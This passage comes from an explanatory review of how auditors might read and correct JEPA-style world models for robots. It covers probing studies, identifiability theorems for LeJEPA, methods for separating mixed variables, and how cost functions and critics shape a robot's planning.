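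The encoder uses some of the same processing to work out direction and to tell possible events from impossible ones. Joseph and colleagues stopped information from being combined between neighbouring parts of the video in the layers around the jump. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on possible and impossible events fell from 78% to 62%. Image recognition hardly changed.

These results suggest that a learned world model may not have a single variable that people can adjust for each physical quantity. A video game's physics engine does have such variables. It stores an object's horizontal and vertical speeds as two numbers, and changing either one affects every calculation that depends on it. In V-JEPA 2, changing the representation along one probe's direction had almost no effect on the motion that the researchers decoded. They had to change it along the directions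 of about 20 probes together to reduce the average error from 83° to 12°. They measured this error with another probe, so they didn't establish that the model would predict a different future.

Reading a model's features is easier than editing them, because a linear probe can add up dozens of features as easily as one. An auditor could therefore have a separate display for each quantity, as long as somebody had chosen the quantities and collected training data for them. It is less clear how well this works in crowded scenes. On videos with several moving objects, the same jump appeared, but the R² for each object's velocity stayed below 0.4.

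### Steering and comparisons between training methods

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, May 2026) reported that a single direction was enough to control how VideoMAE judged physical events. Alam trained a probe on layer 5 of a small version of the model, where it distinguished possible from impossible videos with 70% accuracy. Adding a multiple of the probe's own direction to the representation made the probe classify every test video as impossible, and subtracting it made the probe classify them all as possible.

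This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The probe's score is w · h + b, and Alam added α times w/‖w‖ to h, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The new score is

w · h + b + α‖w‖

so it has to rise with α, whatever the rest of the network does. Alam also found that edits after layer 5 had no effect and took this as a sign that the relevant physics is in layer 5 or earlier. But the probe was reading layer 5, and nothing done in a later layer could reach it. The more informative result is that edits in layers 0 to 4 did change the reading at layer 5, so the added signal survived some further processing. VideoMAE is only an encoder here, and the experiment didn't test whether any prediction about the future changed.

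A month later, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared JEPAs and VideoMAE models with LTX-Video, which generates video, to see whether the training method affects how much information about physics probes can find. In their IntPhys2 test, each scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and a probe succeeds only if it rates both possible clips above both impossible ones. Random ratings would do this one time in six. In the MVP test, a probe has to judge both videos in a closely matched pair correctly, which random guesses would do one time in four. The table gives the best result for each model's largest version.

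| Model | IntPhys2, linear probe | IntPhys2, attentive probe | MVP, linear probe | MVP, attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48% | 65% | 48% | 95% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 39% | 66% | 48% | 94% |
| VideoMAE | 31% | 74% | 36% | 92% |
| LTX-Video | 50% | 48% | 50% | 83% |

The attentive probe is larger than the linear probe and can compare different moments in the video. On MVP, switching from the linear to the attentive probe nearly doubled V-JEPA's score, a bigger change than swapping V-JEPA for any other model. No training method was best in every comparison. The IntPhys2 test set had only 51 scenes, and V-JEPA 2's score there varied by about 12 points between training runs. LTX-Video had the lowest scores with the attentive probe on both tests, so being able to watch a model's output doesn't necessarily make its internal activity easier to read.

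Probes recovered the least physics from the early layers, as in the study by Joseph and colleagues. With a medium-sized probe, V-JEPA 2 scored 16% on IntPhys2 a quarter of the way through the encoder, which is about chance, and 54% three quarters of the way through. Punzo and colleagues also stress that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

Liu tried to turn V-JEPA 2's representations into something like a vocabulary by sorting them into eight symbols. The symbols carried only 0.04 to 0.12 bits of information about the type of action in the video, or 1.2% to 3.9% of the 3 bits that eight symbols can hold, so an auditor would learn very little about the action from them.

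### Good control without good predictions

If a robot does its job well, it's tempting to assume that its world model predicts well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this on three simple simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. They call a world model faithful if predicting the next representation gives the same result as letting the action happen and encoding what follows:

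Pred(Enc(s), a) = Enc(f(s, a))

Here, s is the true state, a is the action, and f is what the world does. The encoder must also give different states different representations, since otherwise a constant output would pass the test. To measure faithfulness, the researchers give the model a starting observation and a recorded series of actions, have it predict several steps from these alone, and compare its predictions with the encoded observations from the real run. A perfect model scores 100%.

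*world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) reports this score alongside each system's performance. The maximum reward on each task is 1,000.

| System | Match after 1 second, average of all tasks | Pendulum reward | Arm reward | Cart and pole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
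| world2vec (better version) | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

TD-MPC2 controlled the pendulum best, although its predictions were poor on average. Like DreamerV3, it learns from rewards and has a policy network and a critic. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that these networks make up for the poor predictions. An auditor reading such a system's log could find sensible actions alongside predicted states that never occurred.

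LeWorldModel has only its predictions and a planner, so bad predictions lead to bad control. Good performance in a plain JEPA planner is therefore some evidence of good predictions. That evidence would be weaker in LeCun's full design, because either the policy network or the critic could help compensate for a poor world model.

Schmidt and colleagues got much better predictions by training their model, world2vec, over many steps at once and having it predict how fast the representation changes. Yet it failed to balance the pole from images. As with the glass door, the encoder can leave something out even when the match score is good. In related tests, a probe recovered the true state with an R² of about 0.80 on this task, compared with at least 0.96 on the other two, so missing information may partly explain the failure.

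Probing the encoder won't reveal errors in the predictor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this by giving a planner a perfect simulator of the cart and pole, then adding errors only to the predicted movements. Probes still recovered the current state perfectly, but the planner's reward fell. To check a prediction, an auditor has to apply the probe to the predicted representation and compare the result with what happened later.

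In systems trained on images, the predicted movement of the pole drifted away from the real one within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. The encoders were part of the problem, since probes recovered positions well but velocities less well, particularly in the systems that learned from images. If a robot's world model represents where people are but not how fast they are moving, its predictions of how close they are will soon be wrong.

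MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and Atari games, was designed to predict rewards, the value of each position and which moves to choose, rather than what the world will look like. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that its training checks only those three predictions, so its internal states can be anything that makes them come out right. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyses MuZero as a model that needs to match the world only in value. If two board positions were equally good and led to equally good continuations, such a model could treat them as the same position and still play as well, but an auditor could not then tell from its internal state where the pieces were.

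*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that even the predicted values became unreliable for ways of playing that differed from those in training. MuZero still plays well partly because a trained network directs its search towards moves whose outcomes the model predicts more accurately. An auditor often wants to know what would have happened if the system had acted differently, but the answer depends on the model's predictions for moves the system seldom makes, which are the least reliable.

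A JEPA that predicts its training data well can also give wrong answers to "what if" questions. If a robot always brakes in front of walls, its world model can learn that walls are followed by slowing down without learning that the brakes cause it. When the planner then considers not braking, the model will predict that the robot slows down anyway. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) points out that the usual JEPA training permits a predictor that ignores the action. In a synthetic test in *Do-JEPA* (2026), the model with the lowest prediction error had no representation of where an action takes effect. The paper's remedy is to run two different actions from exactly the same simulated state, so that any difference between the outcomes must come from the action. An auditor with a simulator could use the same comparison as a test.

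### Changing predictions from the inside

To find out whether a world model uses a piece of information, researchers can change that information and see whether the predictions change. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *RolloutFaith* with three world models, DreamerV3, DIAMOND and STORM, on three games and control tasks. They let each model predict four steps, corrected its internal activity once during the fifth, and then let it predict eight more steps without further correction.

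To make the best possible correction, they copied in the activity the model would have had if it had seen the real scene. This improved the later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, so the activity at those places affects what the model predicts. But the benefit often faded. With STORM on the platform game CoinRun, the correction raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72% to 96%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70% with the correction and 61% without it.

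An auditor wouldn't normally have the correct activity to copy into the model, so Yao and colleagues also tried ten methods that work out a correction from examples, two of them based on probes. With DIAMOND on Crafter, a survival game, the copied activity improved later predictions by an average of 10.8 points. One probe-based edit improved them by 0.2 points, and the other made them 1.1 points worse. Across all 90 combinations of method, model and task, 25 edits that had helped on the validation examples made predictions worse on new ones. The researchers could score the edits because the three models produce images. A JEPA doesn't, so the same experiment would need probes or some other measure of success.

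Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, had more success in a much simpler world of two colliding discs. To change a disc's velocity, they edited the model's 192-number state once, along only four directions. The model then correctly predicted the altered course for 12 steps. The four directions didn't correspond to four physical quantities, and similar edits to a disc's position failed checks that only the position had changed. The model had also trained on examples of altered velocities, which would have made the edits easier.

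A planner of the kind LeCun proposes already has its candidate actions in the log, so auditors don't have to search for them inside the model. In end-to-end models, researchers have had to search for plans, with some success. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes work on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Using linear probes, researchers could read the network's moves about 50 steps in advance, and changing the activity they had probed changed the network's later behavior.

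None of these experiments edited a JEPA's predicted state and then reran its planner. With the coffee robot, an auditor could edit the predicted state until a probe's output put the person half a metre closer, then rerun the planner with the same random seed. If the new plan still had the robot pass behind the person, either the cost module gave closeness too little weight or the probe was measuring something the cost module didn't use.

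## Can training make a world model's variables match the real ones?

Auditors could trust probes more easily if the training method guaranteed how a representation relates to the real world. Researchers call such a guarantee identifiability. The version that would help auditors most is linear identifiability, which means that the learned representation equals the true variables up to a linear transformation. If z is the list of true variables, such as a person's distance and the robot's speed, and h is the representation, then

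h = Az

where A is a fixed matrix with an inverse. Each number in h may still be a blend of distance and speed, but the recipe for the blend is the same in every scene.

A linear probe can reverse the blending, and fitting it takes few labelled examples. With eight true variables, the probe for distance has eight weights and a constant, so nine well-chosen measurements are enough to fit it and a few dozen more to check it. The probe then stays accurate in scenes the auditor never measured. If the representation instead stores the logarithm of the distance, a straight line fitted to measurements at 1 and 3 metres is right at both distances but gives 5.2 metres for a person who is 10 metres away.

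*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives the first proof that training can make a JEPA's variables match the real ones. The proof covers LeJEPA, the training method that LeWorldModel builds on. It assumes an idealised world, so its value to an auditor depends on how closely a real robot's surroundings resemble that world.

### The idealised world and the two training objectives

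The world has N hidden variables, z. A camera turns them into an image, x = g(z), and an encoder f turns the image into a representation, so h(z) = f(g(z)). Training uses pairs of views, such as two frames from a video, and between the two views the variables change from z to z′. Klindt and colleagues make three assumptions about these variables:

- **Independence:** no variable depends on another, and each one changes separately.
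- **Stationarity:** the first and second views have the same overall distribution.
- **Additive noise:** each new value is a function of the old value plus random noise, and the noise doesn't depend on the old value.

The first assumption will often fail for a household robot, because a cup moves with the hand that holds it. The second fails whenever the robot enters an unfamiliar building.

The main result, Theorem 1, also needs the variables to be Gaussian, meaning that each follows a bell curve. After scaling every variable to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the change between views is

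z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's old and new values. Every variable has the same ρ.

LeJEPA's first training objective is to make the representations of the two views similar by minimising the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖². The second is to keep the representation Gaussian, with uncorrelated numbers that each have a variance of 1. LeWorldModel uses this second objective as its penalty against collapse.

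The first objective alone would allow collapse. The second objective isn't enough alone either. Klindt and colleagues showed this by scrambling two variables with a spiral, which rotates each point around the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. The scrambled points have exactly the same Gaussian distribution as the originals, so only the first objective can detect the scrambling.

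Theorem 1 covers both objectives together. If the representation is Gaussian, the average squared distance between views can't fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches that minimum only when

h(z) = Qz

where Q is a rotation or a reflection. With two variables and a rotation of 45°, for example, the encoder's outputs would be (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Neither output is a real variable, but a probe can recover z₁ exactly by subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2.

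### Why a distorted feature scores worse

Because the second objective fixes every output's variance at 1, bringing the two views closer together is the same as raising the correlation between them. A true variable z has a correlation of ρ with its next value. A squared feature, z² − 1, does worse. (Subtracting 1 makes its mean zero.) Given z, its expected next value is

ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1)

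so its correlation is only ρ². In general, a component of degree d keeps a correlation of ρᵈ. Components of different degrees don't correlate with each other, so the correlation of a mixed feature is an average of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, weighted by each component's share of the variance.

With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear feature scores 0.9. A feature that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic scores

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882

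The distortion raises the contribution to the loss, 2(1 − correlation), from 0.2 to 0.236. An encoder that minimizes the loss therefore has only linear outputs. Those outputs must also be uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, so the encoder can only be a rotation or a reflection. Klindt and colleagues checked the argument in Lean, a proof-checking language, taking some standard results as given.

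The theorem doesn't cover V-JEPA 2, because that system prevents collapse in a different way. Probes of V-JEPA 2 needed dozens of features to read a ball's direction.

### Departures from the ideal

Theorem 2 states that, in any world that meets the three assumptions, every best solution is linear only if the variables are Gaussian. With another distribution, the feature that stays most similar between views still rises whenever the variable rises. But it may stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others, as the logarithm did in the distance example, and a linear probe can't correct that.

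Klindt and colleagues argue that important variables are often sums of many small influences, which tend to follow bell curves, but they don't present this argument as evidence. The argument can't apply to yes-or-no facts, such as whether a glass door is closed. In simulations with differently shaped distributions, recovery was best for variables that followed bell curves, but LeJEPA's penalty tolerated extreme values better than a simpler penalty that only made the outputs uncorrelated.

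Real training also stops short of the perfect minimum. Theorem 3 limits the resulting error in a Gaussian world. Let δ be the amount by which the first loss exceeds its minimum, and ε the distance of the outputs from being uncorrelated with a variance of 1. Then for some rotation or reflection Q, the average of ‖h(z) − Qz‖² is at most

D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

Suppose there are two variables, ρ is 0.9, and training ends with a loss of 0.418, compared with a minimum of 0.4. Then δ is 0.018 and D is 0.1. If ε is 0.05, the error is at most 0.1225, or about 6% of the two variables' combined variance of 2. But if the two views are nearly identical and ρ is 0.999, the same δ gives a D of about 9, which makes the limit useless.

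An auditor of a real robot would have trouble using this formula because it requires ρ, the correlation of the true variables. An output with a correlation of 0.882 between views could be an undistorted variable in a world where ρ is 0.882, or the 80–20 mixture in a world where ρ is 0.9. The auditor needs some labelled examples to tell the two apart.

The simulations also covered cases outside the theorems. With encoders designed so that they could undo the scrambling, linear probes recovered up to 2,048 variables with an R² above 0.999. At 4,096 variables, the R² dropped to 0.66 because training used batches of 256 examples, too few to measure the correlations among so many outputs. With batches of 1,024, the R² rose to 0.9994.

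The theorems assume that the encoder has exactly as many outputs as the world has variables, which engineers can't know in advance. In a world with eight variables, an encoder with four outputs kept about half of the information, and it is an open question what determines which half. Fortunately, engineers may be able to detect this problem without labels. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the representation along its main directions, the ratio

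(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

measures how many directions the representation really uses. In both simulated worlds that Klindt and colleagues tried, it equalled the number of outputs until there were as many outputs as true variables, and fell below it after that. Engineers could widen an encoder until the two numbers separate.

A planner also needs a predictor, which LeJEPA doesn't have. Adding one made almost no difference in a test with eight variables, where R² was 0.989 without a predictor and 0.988 with a neural network as the predictor. There is no proof that this result holds in general, since a flexible predictor could compensate for a distorted representation.

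On photographs, where nobody knows the true variables, Klindt and colleagues trained probes to recover nine yes-or-no descriptions that people had given. The probes averaged 67.7% accuracy with LeJEPA and 65.6% with DINOv2, a widely used image encoder trained on far more data, while guessing would score 50%. LeJEPA's lead is encouraging, but an auditor would need much higher accuracy.

### Planning with rotated variables

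Theorem 4 concerns planning. If h(z) = Qz and the cost doesn't change when all the variables rotate together, planning with the representation gives the same best plan, at the same cost, as planning with the true variables. Distance to a goal is a cost of this kind, because rotating two points together doesn't change the distance between them:

‖Qz − Qz*‖ = ‖z − z*‖

LeWorldModel uses this type of cost. But a rule about one variable, such as a minimum distance from people, does change under rotation, which is a problem for a cost module with written safety rules. The theorem also assumes that the world model predicts the effects of actions correctly. Klindt and colleagues prove that the encoder won't hinder a world model from learning those effects, but not that the model will learn them.

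Good planning doesn't require identifiable variables. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much less likely a JEPA's chosen plan is to reach the goal than the best possible plan. For one-step plans, the limit depends on the training error, and for longer plans it grows with the number of steps. The proof doesn't connect any number in the representation to a real quantity, so a planner could stay within the limit even if nobody could tell what its variables represent.

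### A simulated arm with two joints

Klindt and colleagues tested their theory on images of a simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist. They kept the rest of the scene fixed, so the two joint angles determined the whole image. They then trained encoders with two outputs, which in a perfect encoder would be a rotation of the two angles.

For the first set of encoders, they drew the joint angles from a bell curve, used the formula for z′ to produce a second pose, and rendered both. Random exploration might produce similar data, although the arm didn't explore here. A linear probe recovered the angles with an R² of 0.95 when ρ was at least 0.9, and 0.67 when ρ was 0.3.

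The second set of encoders learned from 10,000 recordings of a trained policy controlling the arm. The researchers paired frames at seven time gaps and measured R² in both directions. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

| Gap between frames | Share of the representation explained by the joint angles | Shoulder angle read from the representation | Wrist angle read from the representation |
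|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 2 | −0.47 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The joint angles never explained more than half of the representation. In the best-balanced setting, a gap of eight frames, a probe could still recover the shoulder angle with an R² of 0.80 and the wrist angle with an R² of 0.78. At the shortest gaps, it couldn't recover the wrist angle at all.

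An auditor needs to check both directions because each can miss a problem that the other reveals. Suppose an encoder outputs the two joint angles and two numbers that track shadows. A probe would read both angles perfectly, but the angles would explain only half of the representation. A planner that minimised distance to a goal might then choose a worse pose because its shadows matched better, and the auditor's display of joint angles wouldn't show why. If an encoder instead represented only the shoulder angle, the joint angles would explain all of its output, but a probe couldn't read the wrist angle from it.

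The trouble with the wrist probably arises because it moves faster than the shoulder. At a gap of two frames, the shoulder angle has a correlation of 0.999 with its next value, and the wrist angle 0.996. By the rule for degree-2 components, the square of the shoulder angle has a correlation of about 0.998. An encoder with two outputs can therefore get a lower loss by representing the shoulder twice, once directly and once squared, than by representing both the shoulder and the wrist. At a gap of 16 frames, the wrist's correlation (0.963) is slightly higher than that of the shoulder's square (0.962), and probes also read the wrist best at this gap. The calculation is approximate because the arm's joint angles aren't Gaussian. But in separate simulations with Gaussian variables, Klindt and colleagues saw encoders replace a fast variable with the square of a slow one. This is ruled out only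 if the fastest variable changes less than twice as fast as the slowest. A room with furniture and people doesn't meet that condition, because the people move much faster than the furniture, and the people are what a safety auditor most wants to read.

The arm test can't show which broken assumption hurt the results most. The policy favoured two wrist positions, the joints moved at different speeds, and the shoulder sometimes turned past a half-circle, where very different angles look alike. The researchers also scored every encoder on images of poses drawn from a bell curve. The encoders trained on recordings were therefore tested on a different mix of poses from the one in their training data, which may have lowered their scores.

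The difference between the encoders also affected planned movements. Klindt and colleagues drew straight lines between pairs of poses in each representation and found the nearest real pose to each point along them. The encoder trained on bell-curve data produced movements about as direct as straight lines between the true joint angles, while the one trained on recordings produced detours. The arm and the training method were the same, so an auditor can't judge readability from a system's design alone and has to ask what data it learned from. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than with a robot working near people.

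### Separating the mixed variables

Even when LeJEPA works as intended, it leaves the variables mixed by an unknown rotation. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that has to slide a cup left without disturbing a knife. If one learned variable mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife.

A Gaussian cloud of points looks the same from every angle, so no statistic of the representation can reveal the right rotation. DSReg, a method published in October 2026, instead uses how the image depends on each number. Suppose the cup stays on the left half of the table and the knife on the right. The cup's position then affects one set of pixels and the knife's position affects another. If two numbers each mix the two positions, each number affects both sets. DSReg searches for the rotation in which each number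 affects as little of the image as possible.

The method starts with a trained encoder and a collection of images. Around each of many sample images, it fits a linear formula for how the pixels change as the representation changes. It then chooses the rotation of the representation that minimises the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients. For example, if the cup and the knife have separate variables, a pixel on each object might have a coefficient of 1 for its own object's variable and 0 for the other's, so the sum for the two pixels is 2. Rotating the variables by 45° gives four coefficients of size 0.71, and the sum of their absolute values is 2.83.

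Zheng and colleagues proved that the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers each variable individually, except for its sign and its position in the list. An auditor would then need only a few labelled examples to name the variables. The proof requires linear identifiability, so it also assumes LeJEPA's idealised world, and it adds two conditions. The effects of different variables on an observation must not cancel out, and no two variables may affect exactly the same set of observations. A room's lighting can affect every pixel as long as no other variable does, but the brightness and colour of the room's only lamp would break the second condition because both affect every pixel.

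The proof also may not cover moving objects, because it counts a pixel as affected by a variable if the variable ever changes it. If the cup and the knife can both be anywhere on the table, their positions may affect the same set of pixels over time, even though the two objects never overlap in any one image. DSReg might still separate them in practice, since it fits its formulas around individual images.

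In the tests, DSReg recovered the individual variables almost perfectly when the conditions held. When two variables affected the same observations, it recovered the pair but couldn't separate them, as the theory predicts. It ran with up to 8,192 variables on one graphics card. On rendered scenes with eight variables, it scored within 0.001 of a rotation fitted with the correct labels. It did worse on a set of simple shapes for which the encoder hadn't fully reached linear identifiability. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

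DSReg only rotates the representation, so it loses no information and doesn't require retraining. An outside auditor with a copy of the encoder and suitable images could therefore run it without the developer's help.

### Using actions to tell variables apart

Training can also use a robot's own actions to separate the variables. Braking changes the robot's speed but not its gripper, while a command to the gripper does the reverse. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, proved that a JEPA can recover each variable individually if actions affect the variables in enough different ways, even when the variables aren't Gaussian.

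The proof has two main conditions. For d variables, there must be at least 2d + 1 actions whose effects differ sufficiently, so ten variables require 21 actions. Observations must also determine the complete state, so that two different states never look the same. A camera that can't detect a glass door breaks this condition, and so does a single still image if the state includes speed. Each recovered variable may have a distorted scale, so an auditor would have to fit a separate curve to each one instead of a straight line.

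Liu and colleagues built a version called action-modulated JEPA, which predicts each variable's next value and the uncertainty of that prediction, and lets both depend on the action. They scored it by pairing each learned variable with a true one and averaging their rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. In simulations with five to ten variables, the score ranged from about 0.90 to 0.96. It rose from 0.86 with five different actions to 0.96 with 50, and fell from 0.96 to 0.53 as they hid more of the observations.

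The method also had higher match scores than two other JEPAs on four simulated control tasks with images. On one task, a flexible probe could reconstruct the true state from an older JEPA's representation with an R² of 0.989, although the match score was only 0.485. The representation contained nearly all the information about the state, but its numbers mixed the real variables together. An auditor who looked only at the R² might wrongly conclude that each number in the representation had its own meaning.

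Liu and colleagues also trained the model on recordings from three kinds of robot and tested it on two others. The R² of its predictions stayed above 0.90 for 20 steps. This R² compared predicted representations with encoded ones, so it shows that prediction transferred to new robots, but not that the variables matched real quantities there. The method was less reliable at finding which variables influence which others. In the simulations, it scored about 0.70 on a measure that counts both missed and false connections, where 1 is perfect.

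*Do-JEPA* uses actions more narrowly. Its training compares two runs that differ only in the action, and can also teach the model which object the action affects first. The test used a synthetic system with four objects, each of which passed the effect of a push on to the next, and three irrelevant variables that tended to change along with the action during training. A model that only had to choose one variable as the action's entry point picked an irrelevant one every time. After training on which variable responded first, the model found the right object in 99.95% of cases. However, the researchers had supplied the objects as separate variables, and the paper does not claim to recover such variables from images.

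The order of events is also hard to learn when observations are too far apart in time. If A moves B and B moves C between two frames, the recording looks the same as if A had moved both. In a second synthetic system, the score for finding direct connections fell from 0.999 to 0.337 as more such steps took place between observations. The error in predicting the next state hardly changed, so it did not reveal the problem.

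When the models worked from images, comparing paired runs reduced the error in the predicted effects of actions by 28% on a simulated block-pushing task, measured in the model's own representation. On another pushing task, it reduced the error by about 20% when the researchers changed the objects' mass and friction. Models trained this way from scratch were more than 50% worse at ordinary prediction on that task, but adding the comparison to an already trained model avoided most of this decline. No physical robot can repeat a moment precisely enough for this comparison, so the training needs a simulator.

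## Does a readable cost function make the system correctable?

Engineers can read and edit a cost formula even when nobody can name the variables it scores. In the coffee-cup example, changing one weight sent the robot around the table. An edit like that works in a real system only if the formula determines which plan the system follows, and if the formula's inputs contain the relevant facts.

### The fixed cost and the critic on long plans

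In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost and the critic cover different stretches of time. The intrinsic cost scores one state at a time. Meta AI describes its output as immediate discomfort, such as damage to the robot or the violation of a hard-coded constraint. The critic estimates what the intrinsic cost will be later. To train it, a program takes a stored state s from time τ, looks up the intrinsic cost δ steps later, and adjusts the critic to reduce

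(IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ))²

Both parts of the cost module score every state that the world model predicts, but only the critic estimates what happens after the last predicted state. LeCun gives the critic two purposes. It lets the agent anticipate long-term outcomes without running the slow world model for hundreds of steps, and it lets the configurator set subgoals. The fewer steps the planner looks ahead, the more its assessment of long-term outcomes depends on the critic, which is a trained network.

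Suppose the robot plans five actions ahead and must choose between two corridors. The first five actions cost 2 in either corridor. After that, the left corridor takes 2 more units of time and passes a crowded waiting area, with a closeness score of 6. The right corridor takes 4 more units of time and is empty. Engineers trained the critic when the weight on closeness was 0.2, so it estimates the remaining cost as 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.2 on the left and 4 on the right. The totals are 5.2 and 6, so the robot goes left.

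The engineers now raise the weight to 1. The predicted cost of the rest of the left corridor should be 8, but the critic still outputs 3.2 until they retrain it, so the robot goes left again. The new weight affects the choice only when the crowd is within five actions, and by then the robot may have to turn back.

LeCun also describes an agent that learns goals by watching experts. It infers what they seem to be optimising and stores the result as a trained term in the critic, not as a written formula. He considers a written objective much simpler to engineer than a separate program for each behaviour, and more robust when conditions change, but he doesn't compare it with an objective learned from experts. An auditor would have to test the learned objective from the outside.

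### A short formula and a learned meaning of "close"

V-JEPA 2-AC has no written safety terms and no critic. The whole cost that it minimises, as given in *V-JEPA 2*, is

cost = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here z is the representation of the current image, s is the measured position of the arm, and P is the representation predicted after T actions. The bars mean subtracting the goal's representation from the prediction, number by number, and adding up the absolute differences. Each representation has 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers, all weighted equally. LeWorldModel instead sums the squared differences between two lists of 192 numbers.

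Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the encoder's training determines how much each change in a scene contributes to the distance. If a shadow contributes more than the position of a cup, the planner will choose a plan that matches the shadow over one that puts the cup in the right place, and an auditor could not detect this from the formula.

The formula also depends only on the final predicted state. A plan that swings the arm past somebody's face has the same cost as one that keeps the arm well away, if both are predicted to end in the same position.

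### When the distance misleads the planner

The distance to the goal can fail even in a very simple world. You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, studied LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a task in which a dot has to move from one room to another through a doorway. It succeeded 91% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away in the source recording, but only 27% of the time at 75 steps. In every failed attempt they visualised, the dot got stuck in one area.

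To find out why, the researchers placed the dot at every point on a grid, encoded each image, and calculated the distance between its representation and the goal's. Close to the goal, this distance ranked positions almost correctly. Its rank correlation with the length of the real path was 0.91 there, but −0.17 across both rooms. Some areas far from the goal had lower costs than everything around them, so the planner moved the dot into them and found no better position nearby.

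The representations did contain the dot's position. When You and colleagues drew a map using only which representations were close neighbours, they recovered the layout of the two rooms. The representations seem to lie on a curved surface, so two of them can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface.

To compute the replacement cost, a program encodes a sample of training images and links two representations if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The cost of a predicted state is the length of the shortest route through these links to the goal. With the encoder, predictor and search procedure unchanged, the new cost raised success on the farthest TwoRoom goals from 27% to 95% in the main test.

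You et al. also ran a smaller test with a simulator in place of the learned predictor, so every prediction was correct. The table gives success rates for the most distant goals in three tasks.

| Task | Straight-line cost, learned predictions | Straight-line cost, perfect predictions | Route cost, learned predictions | Route cost, perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
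| Moving a cube | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

Perfect predictions barely helped the planner that used the straight-line distance, so most of its failures on TwoRoom came from the cost. Searching four times as many plans added at most 3.2 percentage points on any task. This is good evidence that engineers can sometimes repair a planner by changing only its cost module. The new cost left many failures on the other two tasks, which involve contact. In those tasks, a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks much like one that is holding it.

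The repair made the cost harder to read because it replaced one line of arithmetic with a network of links between encoded images. You et al. tested it only on starting points and goals from recordings that had also trained the world model. An auditor would want to know what cost it gives to a scene unlike any of those images.

Other researchers have replaced the distance with a learned cost. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes mazes where the only legal route first leads away from the goal. If the planner stops predicting before the cost starts to fall, the necessary first moves look worse than standing still. Predicting further ahead would reveal their benefit, but the planner would have more sequences to search and prediction errors would build up. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) keeps the encoder and predictor fixed and replaces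 the distance with a learned measure of progress. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) learns a cost from the number of steps between moments in recorded demonstrations. This cost depends on direction, so reversing a change can have a higher cost than making it, as it should for a change like spilling a cup of coffee.

In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, trained the encoder itself so that distance would reflect how long it takes to reach the goal. On a task with a wall and a door, their best version succeeded in 71% of attempts, compared with 55% for the best ordinary JEPA, and in mazes the figures were 63% and 54%. They warn that the learned distances are probably less accurate for states far apart. All these learned costs do roughly the job of LeCun's critic, and an auditor has to test them as trained networks.

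Changing the cost function cannot help when the encoder has dropped the objects that matter. Strohm, Wagner and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on a task in which a small disc pushes small objects, and it succeeded in 3 of 1,200 attempts (*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, 2026). A probe's estimate of the disc's position was off by 163 pixels, about the same as always guessing the middle of the disc's range. Different plans had almost identical costs because the predicted states hardly depended on the actions.

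Strohm and colleagues traced the problem to how little of the image changed when the disc moved at random. In their scenes, 0.37% of the image changed per prediction step, compared with 0.64% in a similar task that LeWorldModel could do. An encoder could ignore the disc and the objects and still predict the next representation well. Making the objects bigger didn't help, because the disc still rarely moved them. Success rose to 53% when the researchers made the objects lighter and the disc larger and faster.

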